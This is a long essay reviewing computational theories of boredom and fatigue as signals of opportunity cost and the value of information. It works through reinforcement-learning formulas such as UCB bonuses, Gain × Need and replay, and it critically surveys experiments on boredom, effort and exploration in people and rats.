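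The setting also affected students' choices. Across all pairings, the odds of choosing the harder option were 2.55 times as high in the laboratory as online. Online, students preferred doing nothing to adding 3, but this preference reversed in the laboratory. Embrey and colleagues remark that "do nothing" effectively means "do anything else" to a person at home. That person may have a phone nearby, and can at least look around their own room. But students knew which version they were signing up for, so those who chose the laboratory may have liked effort more to begin with. An experimenter was also present for part of the laboratory session, which may have encouraged students to pick the harder task.

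These choices seem to support Kurzban and colleagues' account, since the alternatives changed what people did. Embrey and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because almost any theory of choice predicts that choices depend on the available options. The account's more distinctive prediction is that people should put less effort into their current task when the alternative is better. Embrey and colleagues found no sign of this. Accuracy on each kind of addition stayed about the same whatever the alternative was, and it was nearly the same online as in the laboratory.

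The comparison between pairings is weaker evidence against the model because each trial lasted only about ten seconds and people couldn't switch tasks until the next one. This doesn't weaken the comparison between settings, because phones and other distractions were available online throughout. A more serious concern is that the main analysis may have left out the people who withdrew their effort. It excluded 13 online participants who admitted doing something else during the study and 8 more who got fewer than a quarter of the answers right on one of the addition tasks. But the results hardly changed when the researchers analysed everyone together.

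Participants' ratings raise another problem. In the laboratory, participants rated adding 1 as less boring when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 3. The model predicts this if doing nothing was the worse alternative. But they also rated both addition tasks as more demanding when the alternative was doing nothing. If the sense of effort measures opportunity cost, a worse alternative should have made the tasks seem less demanding. Simple contrast would explain both ratings, because any sum looks harder and more interesting next to an empty screen. Online, the ratings did not differ between pairings.

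### Boredom with nothing better to do

If boredom reflects the value of the best alternative, it is hard to see why a participant alone in the laboratory, looking at the words "do nothing", should be bored. She has given up very little, because she can't look at her phone and the only other activity on offer, adding 3 to some digits, earns her nothing.

Adding 3 seems to attract her mainly because it is less boring than doing nothing. Her choice may show that the task has some value to her, but if that value comes from her boredom, it is circular for the model to use it to explain why she is bored.

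Charney's (2013) main objection in *Can tasks be inherently boring?* is that "Boredom dictates opportunity costs, not vice versa." He imagines two friends, Amy, who can happily play chess for hours, and Peter, who finds it so tedious that he forfeits after ten minutes. Peter would rather do almost anything else, but Charney thinks this is because chess bores him. He also compares watching the second hand of a clock for three hours with piloting a simulated spacecraft for the same time and pay. A person gives up the same outside activities in either case, but only watching the clock is boring.

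The spacecraft is the easier case. If the flight is worth 8 units a minute, the clock is worth 2 and the best outside activity is worth 5, the model correctly implies that only the person watching the clock should want to leave. Charney reads Kurzban and colleagues as counting only external benefits such as pay, but the model can include enjoyment without changing its structure. Peter's case is harder because it requires explaining why chess is worth so little to him. Saying that it bores him would be circular, so one has to say what the low value consists of without mentioning boredom, for instance that Peter is learning nothing from the game. Agrawal and colleagues build a formal model along these lines, which also shows how boredom can grow with time.

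A defender of the opportunity-cost model could say that the participant in the empty room can always daydream. That helps only if she could enjoy it, and bored people often can't get absorbed in their own thoughts either. A more promising explanation is that the brain uses a rough estimate of what is usually available. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein say that, on the opportunity-cost model, mental effort should reflect a person's expectations as well as her surroundings, and the same could be true of boredom. Someone whose time is normally worth 6 units a minute may stay bored at 5 even when everything else within reach is worth 1. Her boredom would then be mistaken, but it would come from a rule that is usually right. Researchers could test this explanation, which predicts that boredom lessens as people learn that nothing better is available. A patient confined to a hospital room, for example,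 should be less bored once he has stopped expecting anything to happen. If boredom stays high long after people have adjusted their expectations, this explanation is wrong.

More broadly, opportunity cost can be made to fit any result. If the proofreader stops, we can say she had something better to do, and if she continues, we can say she didn't. Expectations and daydreams make this easier because nobody can observe them. The model is testable only if researchers estimate the value of each activity first and then predict boredom from those values. They could estimate the values by asking people how much money they would accept to spend ten minutes on each activity. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein report that researchers have already begun to price mental effort in a similar way. Researchers would also have to price some activities that people don't find boring, or the prices might measure only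 how much people dislike being bored.

Once researchers have measured these values, they can test the model's most specific claim, that boredom depends only on the difference in value between the task and its best alternative. The proofreader should be about as bored when her list is worth 7 and the index is worth 8 as when they are worth 5 and 6. Adding a bonus of 2 to the list should relieve her boredom, and adding the same bonus to the index should bring it back. If the second bonus made no difference, her boredom would depend on the value of the list and not on the value of the index.

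## How can a task that still pays become boring?

The proofreader earns as much for her hundredth reference as for her first, and the index she could be working on instead is worth no more at noon than it was at nine. Pay alone therefore can't explain why she is more bored by noon. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a complete opportunity-cost theory must explain why boredom grows over time and specify which alternatives create the cost. They propose that the value of an activity includes what a person can learn from it as well as what it pays. As the proofreader works, she has less left to learn from the list, while the amount she could learn elsewhere may grow.

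### Reward plus information

In reinforcement learning, Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s*, given what it knows now. An action can be worth more than this if it teaches the agent something that improves its later choices. The value of information (VOI) is the expected gain in later reward from what an action teaches. An action's full value is therefore:

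Total value(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + VOI(*s*, *a*)

In this model, boredom tracks how far the total value of the present task falls below that of the best alternative. Suppose checking the reference list pays the proofreader 5 units a minute and at first also teaches her the publisher's house style, which is worth another 2. Working on the index pays 4 and would teach her something worth 2. The list is worth 7 in total and the index 6, so she isn't bored. By the third day she knows the house style, so the list is worth only 5, while the index is still worth 6. She is now bored with the list, even though it pays the same as before and more than the index.

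It is not quite clear which quantity boredom is supposed to measure. Agrawal and colleagues describe it both as a signal of the value of exploring and as the state of doing a task with too little total value, but the two can differ. A research assistant who learns something every day might be offered a dull job at three times the salary. Her present job may now have the lower total value, but it would be odd to say that the offer has made it boring. This suggests that boredom tracks only the value of information. But then extra reward shouldn't relieve boredom, and the charity donation in Westgate and Wilson's experiment did.

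### A bonus for neglected options

An agent needs some way to estimate the VOI. One common rule, called Upper Confidence Bound or UCB, gives each option a bonus that depends on how often the agent has tried it:

VOI ≈ √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of choices the agent has made so far, *nᵢ* is the number of times it has chosen option *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an agent has made 100 choices, 90 of one option and 10 of another. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the familiar option gets a bonus of √(9.2/90), or about 0.32, and the neglected one gets √(9.2/10), or about 0.96. The agent adds each bonus to the option's average reward and picks the option with the higher total, so it will try the neglected option unless the familiar one's average reward is at least 0.64 higher.

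If the agent sticks with the familiar option until it has made 1,000 choices, that option's bonus falls to about 0.12 and the other's rises to about 1.18. The familiar option can therefore lose its lead even if its reward doesn't drop.

UCB is only a rough guide to how much an agent stands to gain from exploring. For example, it doesn't account for how many choices remain. On the last turn of a game, the neglected option still gets its full bonus, although the agent will never use what it learns.

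### Gain and Need

Agrawal and colleagues give a formula that does take the future into account:

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much the new information would improve a later choice, on average. Need is how often the agent expects to face that choice again, with later occasions counting for less.

To calculate the Gain from trying an action *x*, suppose that it yields a reward *r*. The agent revises its estimates of what each action is worth, from *q* to *q*′, and changes its policy from π to π′. Averaging over the possible rewards gives:

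Gain(*s*, *x*) = Σᵣ p(*r*) × Σₐ [π′(*a* | *s*) − π(*a* | *s*)] × *q*′(*s*, *a*)

The square brackets contain the change in the probability of choosing each action. Multiplying each change by the action's revised value and adding the results shows how much better the new policy is than the old one, in light of what the agent has just learned. The agent doesn't know beforehand which reward it will get, so it weights each result by its probability, p(*r*). (Where the reward can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the first sum.)

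Information that would not change the agent's choices has no Gain. If the proofreader would stay with the list no matter what the index paid, learning what it pays is worth nothing to her, however uncertain she is.

Need is a sum over future occasions:

Need(*s*, *x*) = Σᵢ γ^*i* × P(the agent is in state *s* after *i* more steps)

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts. If γ is 0.9, the next occasion has a weight of 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and so on. For an agent that faces the same choice at every step forever, these weights add up to 9. The sum starts at *i* = 1 because the agent uses the present occasion to get the information.

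Trying a new café near your office and trying one on the last day of a holiday abroad might have the same Gain, since either could be better than your usual place. But you could return to the one near your office for years, so its Need is much higher.

### An option that changes while nobody is looking

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. The steady option always gives a reward of 1. The drifting option's reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at every step, with equal probability, and the agent sees the current reward only by choosing that option. The drifting option's expected reward stays at 0, so an agent that considered only expected reward would never choose it.

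Checking the drifting option loses the agent 1 on average, because it gives up a certain reward of 1 for an expected reward of 0. After two steps, the drifting option has a one in four chance of having reached 2. If it has, the agent can switch and earn 1 more than before on each later trial. Otherwise, the agent returns to the steady option and gains nothing. The average gain is therefore 1/4 per later trial, which makes up for the lost reward after about four later trials.

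After four steps, the drifting option is at 2 with probability 4/16 and at 4 with probability 1/16. These values would earn the agent 1 or 3 more per trial, so the average gain is 4/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 3 = 7/16.

| Steps since the start | Possible values of the drifting option (probability) | Average gain per later trial | Later trials needed to repay a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 (1/4), 0 (1/2), 2 (1/4) | 1/4 | 4 |
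| 4 | −4 (1/16), −2 (4/16), 0 (6/16), 2 (4/16), 4 (1/16) | 7/16 | about 2.3 |

The possible losses grow as fast as the possible gains, but they matter less because the agent gets a bad result only once before going back. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of being able to switch back if the drifting option later falls below 1.

Whether the agent looks depends on how much it values the future. With a discount factor of 0.7, Need is about 2.33. This makes the VOI about 0.58 after two steps, less than the cost of a look, and about 1.02 after four, slightly more than the cost. The agent should therefore stay with the steady option at first and leave it later, even though its reward has never changed.

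In this example, the agent never has anything to learn from the steady option. Its boredom grows only because it becomes less certain about the other option. If the other option were fixed at 0 and the agent knew this, it would never have a reason to leave. The model therefore predicts that people will get bored more slowly if they are confident that nothing is changing elsewhere, at least after they have mastered their current task.

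An agent can also become restless too quickly. Agrawal and colleagues simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 at one end and 5 at the other, and reshuffled the rewards every five trials. The agent gave each end a bonus of 5 × (1 − e^(−*kN*)), where *N* is the number of trials since its last visit and *k* sets how fast its uncertainty returns. After five trials away, the bonus is 0 if *k* is 0, about 1.1 if *k* is 0.05, and about 4.6 if *k* is 0.5. The agent earned the most reward when *k* was 0.05. It probably missed changes in the rewards when it had no bonus and checked the poorer end too often when *k* was 0.5. How quickly an agent should get bored therefore depends on how quickly its world changes.

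### Tasks that are too easy or too random

In the model, a task can be boring because it is too predictable or too random. If a task is so easy that the agent always knows what will happen, the result never changes its estimates, so Gain is zero. Gain is also zero if the agent is betting on a coin that it knows to be fair. It can't predict any single toss, but no toss gives it a reason to bet differently next time. Geana and colleagues found that people guessing numbers were least bored when the numbers followed a pattern they could learn.

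A task doesn't have to be random to have this effect. In a mathematics lecture, the symbols on the board can seem as unpredictable as coin tosses to a student who lacks the background, while a student who has it could learn a lot from them. Neither student knows at the start how much she will learn, so even the one who can't follow the lecture should find it interesting for a few minutes, until she gives up hope of understanding it.

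Agrawal and colleagues add that difficulty affects expected reward. If a task is too hard, the agent will probably fail. If it is too easy, the agent could be doing something else at the same time, so doing the easy task alone means giving up the reward from the other activity. They cite a survey in which workers coped with boredom by reading novels or writing letters on the job.

The night nurse is a harder case. Her patients' lives depend on her, so Q should be very large, and the total should stay large even if VOI is zero. The model seems to imply that work this important can't be boring. Westgate and Wilson avoid this result because they treat undemanding work as a cause of boredom in its own right. One possible reply is that what matters is the value of watching the monitors right now, not the value of the whole job. An extra minute of staring at the screens may add very little if an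 alarm will sound when something goes wrong, though this reply is weaker if there is no alarm.

### Why a longer future favours exploring

An agent with more choices ahead can use what it learns more times, so its Need is higher. Agrawal and colleagues compared simulated games of two and ten choices, using a discount factor of 0.5. In the short game, only one choice follows the first, so Need is 0.5. In the long game, nine follow, and Need is just under 1. The VOI is therefore almost twice as high in the long game, and the simulated agent was more likely to choose the uncertain option. People also explore more in longer games.

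If boredom tracks this value, a proofreader who is about to retire should find her routine less boring than a colleague with 20 years to go, other things being equal. But she may also be looking forward to retirement, which would make the alternatives to proofreading more attractive.

### Fatigue as the value of replay

Agrawal and colleagues explain fatigue in a similar way, but the information comes from thinking rather than trying something new. For example, a chess player who knows the rules still has to work out what they imply to find the best move, and this takes time that the player could have spent playing.

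Agrawal and colleagues base the theory on studies of rats. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat rests, these cells often fire in sequences that correspond to routes through its surroundings, which is known as replay. The theory treats replay as simulated experience that lets the rat work out which earlier steps lead to a reward. Replay mostly happens when a rat is still, probably because the hippocampus can represent only one location at a time. Replay therefore has an opportunity cost, since the rat can't run to food while replaying a route.

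The net value of one replay is:

γ^τ × (improvement in later reward) − (1 − γ^τ) × (reward expected from acting now)

τ is the ratio of the time a replay takes to the time a physical action takes. Rats replay routes at about 1,000 centimetres a second and run at about 40, so τ is about 0.04. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent expects a total reward of 10 from acting now, the delay reduces that total by only about 0.04. The agent should pause for any replay that would improve its later reward by more than that. Agrawal and colleagues identify fatigue with the state in which the gain from replay exceeds the loss from delay.

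Their simulated agent learned a maze in three phases. At first it did not replay, because it had not found the reward and had nothing to work out. Then it replayed a lot, and it stopped once it knew the best route. It replayed less in a smaller maze, as the theory requires if harder tasks are more tiring.

The theory also explains why some breaks help more than others. In one experiment, people partway through a task that required sustained attention either rested, did a different task, or carried on. Those who rested did best afterwards, and those who carried on did worst. Those who did a different task fell in between, and did better the less that task overlapped with the main one. On this account, a similar task occupies the mental systems that replay needs.

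Fatigue should therefore be greatest while a person is still learning, and boredom should set in once she has mastered a task or can't learn any more from it. A new proofreader should get tired before she gets bored, while an expert who can check references automatically should get bored but hardly tired. It is hard to believe, though, that anyone could do skilled work for ten hours and hardly get tired. One study also found evidence against this account, because a dull task raised people's fatigue ratings more than a demanding one did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may have confused participants, or that mind-wandering tired them.

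When Agrawal and colleagues published their theory, nobody had directly tested the link between fatigue and replay. They propose disrupting offline processing, for instance with magnetic stimulation of the brain, and measuring whether people become more tired and more inclined to rest. Just preventing people from resting would not be enough, because they would also get tired if they were using up some resource. People with a damaged hippocampus probably still get tired. This need not refute the theory, since other parts of the brain may do similar processing, or may detect that replay would be useful even when the hippocampus can't carry it out.

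Fatigue and boredom are harder to tell apart when an agent uses replay to plan how to explore. The agent in the T-shaped maze did this, and it kept replaying even after long practice because the rewards kept changing. Agrawal and colleagues are unsure whether to call this fatigue or boredom, and suggest it may correspond to mind-wandering.

### What the model leaves out

Except in special cases, no agent can calculate the VOI exactly. It would have to consider every result it might get, what it would choose after each one, what it might learn from that choice, and so on. With two options that each have two possible results, there are four possibilities at every step, which makes about a million sequences over 10 steps and about a trillion over 20. If boredom tracks the VOI, it must rely on an estimate that takes less computation, such as the UCB bonus or the rate at which the agent is improving.

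*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) models an agent that is penalized for computing. The larger the penalty, the less the agent's uncertainty leads it to explore, whether the game is long or short. This matches reports that people explore less deliberately, and repeat their choices more, when they are short of time or have to hold something in memory. The model does not include boredom, but if boredom also depends on such calculations, a busy person might stay with a familiar task because she can't spare the effort to consider anything else.

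Gain × Need is itself an approximation, and it can undervalue a look. It includes every later use of what the agent learns from that look, but not the value of what the agent might go on to learn afterwards. In the example above, the drifting option is at either −1 or 1 after a single step. Neither is better than the steady option, so Gain is zero. But finding it at 1 would be useful, because the agent could then try it again with no expected loss, staying if it rose to 2 and leaving if it fell to 0.

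The model's largest omission is the source of the agent's goals. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning takes rewards as given and doesn't explain why copying references is worth so little to most people. This limits their answer to Charney's example of Peter and Amy. Peter is a weak player and may have more left to learn from chess than Amy does, yet chess bores him and not her. Under the model, he could have little Need for chess because he doesn't expect to play again. But if he doesn't expect to play again because chess bores him, the explanation is circular. To avoid this, the model has to take his lack of interest in chess as given.

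### Recent tests and rival models

The model implies that better alternatives make a task more boring. *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs* (Embrey, Mason and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, changing how much money an alternative task paid had no effect on how people rated or performed their main task. In the other two, changing how enjoyable the alternative was may have affected people's ratings of boredom and effort, but it did not change their speed or accuracy. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people may avoid demanding tasks because they dislike making errors.

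The result for money counts against the claim that boredom tracks total value, since higher pay should raise the alternative's Q. It is less of a problem if boredom tracks only the value of information (VOI). To test that version, experimenters would need to vary how much people could learn from the alternative while keeping its pay and enjoyment the same.

Boredom may instead depend on how much information a person takes in, whether or not it is useful. In *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom*, Seiler, Elpelt and colleagues (2025) gave people texts with a known information content and measured how much of it they perceived. People who took in less information were more bored, and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder took in less than a comparison group. The amount a person takes in depends on the reader as well as the text. A blank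 page offers almost no information to anybody, and a page of German poems offers a lot only to someone who reads German.

These findings fit the VOI model too, since a person can't learn from information she doesn't take in. The two accounts differ on information that has no use. A detective novel is full of such information, and few readers expect that knowing who the murderer is will improve their later decisions. If boredom depends on how much information a person takes in, the novel isn't boring because it provides plenty. Explaining this with the VOI model requires assuming either that the pleasure of reading is part of Q, or that the brain treats all new information as valuable because it so often is.

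*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) links tedium to progress. It defines the return on a step of thinking as the progress the step makes towards the goal, divided by the effort it takes. Someone solving a problem gets stuck when this return stays low, and tedium arises when a long series of repetitive steps achieves little. The remedy may be to find a better way of representing the problem, not necessarily to leave it. This could explain why a bored proofreader might stay on the job but write a program to check the italics. But the account doesn't easily explain why boredom grows over time. Each reference she checks moves her the same distance towards the end of the list, so the return is steady unless the work gets harder, yet the hundredth reference is more boring than the first.

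Other theories explain boredom without a comparison between tasks. Danckert and Gopal (2024), in *Boredom as information processing*, discuss a model in which boredom arises when an agent's surroundings become too predictable. This model addresses a problem for theories in which the brain tries to minimise its prediction errors. An agent that did only this could retreat to a dark room, where nothing would ever surprise it, but boredom would drive it to leave. The set-point theory of Trudel and colleagues also involves no comparison between tasks, though they have not yet turned it into a computational model. They object that Agrawal and colleagues describe what people do when they feel bored or strained but miss the broader function the two feelings share, which is to signal that engagement is outside its best range.

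An experiment could separate these theories from the VOI model. Two groups with the same desired level of engagement would do the same task. Beforehand, one group would learn that another task in the next room had changed since they last tried it, and the other group would learn that it had not. If boredom depends only on the current task and the person's own standards, both groups should be equally bored. If the VOI model is right, the group that heard about the change should be more bored, provided they expect to be able to use what they would find out there. The experimenters would have to check that the news did not raise people's desired level of engagement, since the set-point theory could then explain the same result.

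## Does boredom make people and animals explore?

If boredom reflects the value of exploring, bored people should try more new things than interested people, and learn something useful from doing so. The obvious test is to bore some people and not others, then count how often each group explores. Few experimenters have done exactly this. More often they change something about a task, such as how much there is to learn from it, and measure boredom, exploration or both.

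Escape is also easy to mistake for exploration. A student who walks out of a dull lecture may want to find out whether the one next door is better, or she may just want to leave. Boredom could be a control signal in either case. But if any change would have satisfied her, her leaving is poor evidence that boredom tracks the value of information.

### Guessing numbers for points

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016). In the first, 25 undergraduates used a slider to guess the next number, from 0 to 100, that a virtual machine would produce. They played 24 games of 30 guesses, and closer guesses earned more points. In the "Gaussian" games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so players could improve by learning it. In the "Random" games every number was equally likely, so they could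 not improve. In the "Certain" games players saw each number before guessing and only had to copy it.

*Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), the thesis that first reported the experiments, gives average boredom ratings of about 80 in the Certain games, 63 in the Random games and 41 in the Gaussian games. Ratings in the Random games started close to those in the Gaussian games and ended close to those in the Certain games, probably because players needed several guesses to realise there was no pattern. The VOI model predicts the same rise in boredom for a student in a lecture she can't follow.

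Players were less bored in games where their guesses improved more. In the 2016 paper, improvement accounted for 26% of the variation in boredom (R² = 0.26), while the thesis reports an R² of 0.58 for what appears to be the same analysis. Both figures come from averages over groups of games, which hide much of the variation between games, so the link for individual games is probably weaker than either figure suggests.

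Geana and colleagues manipulated how much players could learn and measured how bored they were. But the Certain games were also the easiest, so their high boredom ratings could be due to a lack of challenge rather than a lack of information. A lack of information also doesn't easily explain why players still rated a Gaussian game as less boring than a Certain game late in the game, when they had little left to learn. Geana suspects that they were reluctant to move the boredom slider far from their previous rating.

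The second experiment let 20 students leave a game whenever they liked. A game could last up to 100 guesses, and the next one was equally likely to be of any type. The session took about 50 minutes however many games they played, so nobody could get home sooner by leaving. To earn the most money, a player should have stayed in every Certain game to the end and left the others until a Certain one came up. Nobody did this. All of the players left every game early, and they stayed longest in the Gaussian games. (One of the paper's tests implies 24 players, not 20, so there is a mistake somewhere in the figures.)

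Leaving the Certain games cost each player only about $1 or $2. But Geana also mentions a pilot study in which people could earn up to $40, about three times the normal payment, for a monotonous task from which they learned nothing. They still quit much earlier than someone interested only in the money would have.

This experiment did not measure boredom, so its link to boredom depends on the ratings from the first one. It's also doubtful that the players explored usefully. Geana and colleagues point out that someone who sees more games may learn to tell the Gaussian ones from the Random ones sooner. That can't explain why players left the Certain games, which they could recognise immediately and which paid best. Geana and colleagues also suggest that people have a general bias towards exploring, which is useful outside the laboratory even if it wasn't here. A simple wish to escape the current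 game would explain the result equally well.

### Waiting for something better

In the third experiment, 40 students spent 20 minutes playing 72 short games with two virtual slot machines. At the start of each game, they saw three payouts from one machine and one from the other. Picking the less familiar machine even though its payouts looked lower counted as exploring. Some games allowed one free choice and others six, so exploring was useful only in the six-choice games.

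The students knew from the start what they would do after the slot machines. Ten would watch an educational video that other people had rated as highly interesting, and ten would count the words in an article about mathematical typography. The rest would play a colour-matching game or more slot machines. Students who expected the video found the slot machines more boring than did those who expected to count words.

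Here the experimenters did manipulate boredom, though indirectly. The result supports the opportunity-cost account, but it may also be a simple contrast effect. A later experiment by Embrey and colleagues did not support the account, because the pay for an alternative task made no difference to people's ratings.

Students who were more bored explored more in the longer games, but the relationship was not statistically reliable in the shorter games. The reported statistics correspond to correlations of about 0.39 in the longer games and 0.23 in the shorter ones. The sample is too small to show a real difference between these correlations, so the contrast between the games is not good evidence that the exploration was useful.

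Bored students gave more weight to trying the unfamiliar machine, and their choices were noisier. Noisy choices can help a person discover things, but people also make them when they stop paying attention. The analysis also related exploration to each student's boredom rating, so it doesn't show that expecting the video caused anyone to explore. If expecting the video did cause exploration, that exploration was misplaced, because trying the other slot machine didn't make the video come any sooner.

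Geana's thesis also includes a game in which leaving a wave of enemies early was the right choice. Twenty people controlled an archer who faced seven waves of enemies and then their leader. The average position of each wave was a clue to where the leader would appear, so players soon had less to learn from an early wave than from the next one. Players had 150 arrows for up to 245 enemies. Hitting an enemy earned 1 point, and hitting the leader earned 30.

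As Geana's model predicted, players left the early waves sooner than the later ones, and their first shots at each new wave became more accurate. So they were willing to give up easy points to learn something useful. But Geana did not ask them how bored they were, and a simpler explanation for staying longer in the later waves is that leftover arrows were worth nothing.

### Choosing variety

Players in these games could use what they learned to earn points. Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) removed that incentive in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*. Participants repeatedly chose between two buttons, neither of which earned them anything. One button always showed the same picture of an everyday object, and the other showed pictures from a set of 449. Across three experiments with 142 people, participants came to choose the varied button about 80%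 of the time. A version with spoken words gave similar results.

People who avoided the monotonous button more also reported more boredom. The correlation was 0.30 among the first 49 participants and 0.32 among another 53. The experimenters manipulated monotony but only measured boredom, so these correlations don't show that boredom caused the avoidance.

In a fourth experiment, 148 people chose between sets of various sizes. Their preference for variety was stronger when the sets contained 8 pictures and 1 picture than when they contained 64 and 8, although one set was eight times as large as the other in both cases. Seiler and colleagues explain this with entropy, which measures how unpredictable a sequence is:

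H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's clicks on a button that have produced picture *i*. Suppose she has clicked each button 16 times. The button with one picture has an entropy of 0 bits. If the button with 8 pictures has shown each twice, its entropy is 3 bits. If the button with 64 pictures has shown 16 different ones, its entropy is 4 bits, because she hasn't yet seen the rest. The difference in entropy she has experienced is therefore 3 bits between the 1-picture and 8-picture buttons, but only 1 bit between the 8-picture and 64-picture buttons. A model that combined this difference with each person's habitual preference for one button predicted up to 77% of choices correctly.

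These choices may not count as exploration. After a few dozen clicks, a participant knows roughly what each button does, so when she chooses the varied one, she is exploiting the option she already believes is better. The pictures are also of no use to her later. The results therefore fit better with the view that people want a steady supply of information than with the view that they want only information they can use.

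Variety didn't relieve the boredom either. Average boredom ratings rose from 35% of the scale before the task to 91% afterwards, whichever button people favoured.

People may even accept something unpleasant for the sake of a change. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* (Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on this by Bench and Lench. People who had looked at pleasant pictures for several minutes preferred to see unpleasant ones next, and those who had looked at unpleasant pictures preferred pleasant ones.

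### Forbidden objects and virtual berries

In *The Desire to Act*, Struk (2019) had people sit either in an empty room or in one full of things they were not allowed to touch. The first version of the experiment, with 161 students, was inconclusive. Among those who followed the instructions, median boredom was 5 out of 9 with the forbidden objects and 3 in the empty room, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference disappeared when Struk included the students who broke the rules.

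Struk then registered a plan to repeat the comparison and carried it out with 229 students. The wait was 15 minutes instead of 10, and a camera hidden in a coffee mug recorded who followed the rules. Median boredom was 4 with the objects and 3 without them, a reliable difference with or without the rule-breakers in the analysis. Students in the room with objects also reported a stronger desire to do something.

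The rule-breakers acted on that desire. In the first study, some students used the forbidden objects, and others looked through desk drawers or did squats in the empty room. More people broke the rules when there were objects to play with (38% versus 26% in the first study and 25% versus 16% in the second), but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. In the first study, students who broke the rules in the room with objects were less bored than those who obeyed, so breaking the rules seems to have relieved their boredom. The second study found no reliable difference of this kind.

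Another experiment by Struk tested more directly whether boredom makes people explore. Struk randomly assigned 281 students to an easy, medium or hard version of a game in which they caught falling apples. The students then spent five minutes gathering berries in a large virtual field, where moving around used up some of the juice they had collected. Struk expected boredom from the easy game to make people search for new patches of berries, and boredom from the hard game to make them stay and pick what they had found.

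Students who had played the easy game were the most bored, yet they then explored less of the field than those who had played the medium game. Students who had played the hard game also explored less than the medium group, although they had been no more bored. This counts against the simple claim that boredom makes people explore. Within the easy group, students who had been more bored spent more time searching between patches, while within the hard group they spent less. Struk predicted this pattern, but it is a correlation and appeared on only some of the measures.

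The berry game may have produced a weak result because it relieved the boredom it was supposed to reveal. The experiment in *Boredom and Media Multitasking* had a similar problem. It made some people bored and others interested, then gave them a memory task during which they could also use other media. The bored group used other media no more often than the interested group. Hardly anyone used them at all, and both groups were equally bored by the end, so the researchers suspect that the effect of the first stage had worn off.

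### Attention that wanders off

People can also explore without leaving a task, by paying attention to something else. Wiesner, Meyer and Lindner (2021), in *Detours increase local knowledge*, looked for benefits of doing this. They had 61 students copy out a text for eight minutes, and 32 of them had to leave out every *e* and *n*. All the students then made 50 decisions about which of two numbers was larger, while trying to ignore pictures beside the numbers. After a ten-minute break, they took a surprise memory test on the pictures.

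Students who had left out letters took about 11 seconds longer over the number task, which lasted about three and a half minutes. They made no more mistakes than the other students, and they later recognised the pictures better. Across both groups, slower students tended to remember more of the pictures (a correlation of 0.35). The memory advantage of the students who had left out letters was about the same for dull pictures, such as grey bread, as for appealing ones, such as chocolate cake. Wiesner and colleagues take this as a sign of exploration, because students who only wanted a treat after hard work should have looked mainly at the appealing pictures.

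The experiment manipulated effort and did not measure boredom. It may even count against a link with boredom, because Wolff and Martarelli argue that plain copying is the more boring task, and the students who did it paid less attention to the pictures. The benefit also depended on the experimenters testing people on the pictures, and outside the laboratory people are never tested on most of what they notice while distracted.

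Someone with nothing to look at can still explore her own thoughts. Martarelli and Baillifard (2024), in *Mind-wandering as an exploratory response to boredom*, imagine a passenger on a long train journey who is bored with her book. When she notices her mind drifting from one topic to another, she tries to read again. When that fails, she looks out of the window and starts planning her weekend, and for a while she isn't bored. They use the philosopher Chandra Sripada's idea that drifting thoughts resemble exploration and directed thinking resembles exploitation. A person may come across an idea while her mind wanders and then work it out deliberately.

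Martarelli and Baillifard tested this with data from 66 people who visited a virtual waiting room nine times, for four minutes each. People's minds wandered more when they were more bored. Mind wandering also increased over the visits, but only among people whose boredom was low or moderate. Martarelli and Baillifard suggest that some participants learned to keep boredom down by letting their minds wander. It is equally possible that people who enjoyed daydreaming had never found the room very boring. The study measured boredom but did not manipulate it, and the analysis was exploratory.

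Mind wandering can be a symptom of boredom as well as a relief from it. Martarelli and Baillifard argue that it relieves boredom when people are content to let their thoughts drift, but worsens boredom when they are trying to control their thoughts. For example, someone might enjoy a daydream on a train but be annoyed by the same daydream during an exam.

They also describe an experiment by Irving and colleagues that did manipulate how boring a video was. People who had watched the boring video came up with more unusual ideas on a creativity test. But mind wandering was linked to better ideas only among people who had watched the interesting video. Boredom may therefore make thoughts range more widely without making them more productive.

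### Electric shocks and short videos

The best-known study of people alone with their thoughts is *Just Think* (2014), by Timothy Wilson and colleagues. In one experiment, people first tried a mild electric shock and rated how pleasant it was. They were then told to sit for 15 minutes and entertain themselves by thinking, but they could press a button to shock themselves again. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people pressed it because being alone with their thoughts was so unpleasant.

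Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, point out that 57% of the participants never pressed the shock button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Since a shock lasted a second or two at most, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the time thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) reply that they had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised when people did not enjoy it much, even with time to prepare and a choice of topics.

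*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports later experiments in which an even larger share of participants, between 63% and 89%, pressed the button to shock themselves. One experiment helped some participants think pleasant thoughts and others think unpleasant ones. This changed how much they enjoyed the session but had no reliable effect on the number of shocks, so people were probably not pressing the button mainly to escape bad thoughts.

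The participants may still have shocked themselves to escape monotony. The original experiment can't settle this because everyone sat in the same bare room, so there was no comparison group that was less bored. The shocks were also hardly useful exploration, since the participants already knew what one felt like and could learn little of use from another.

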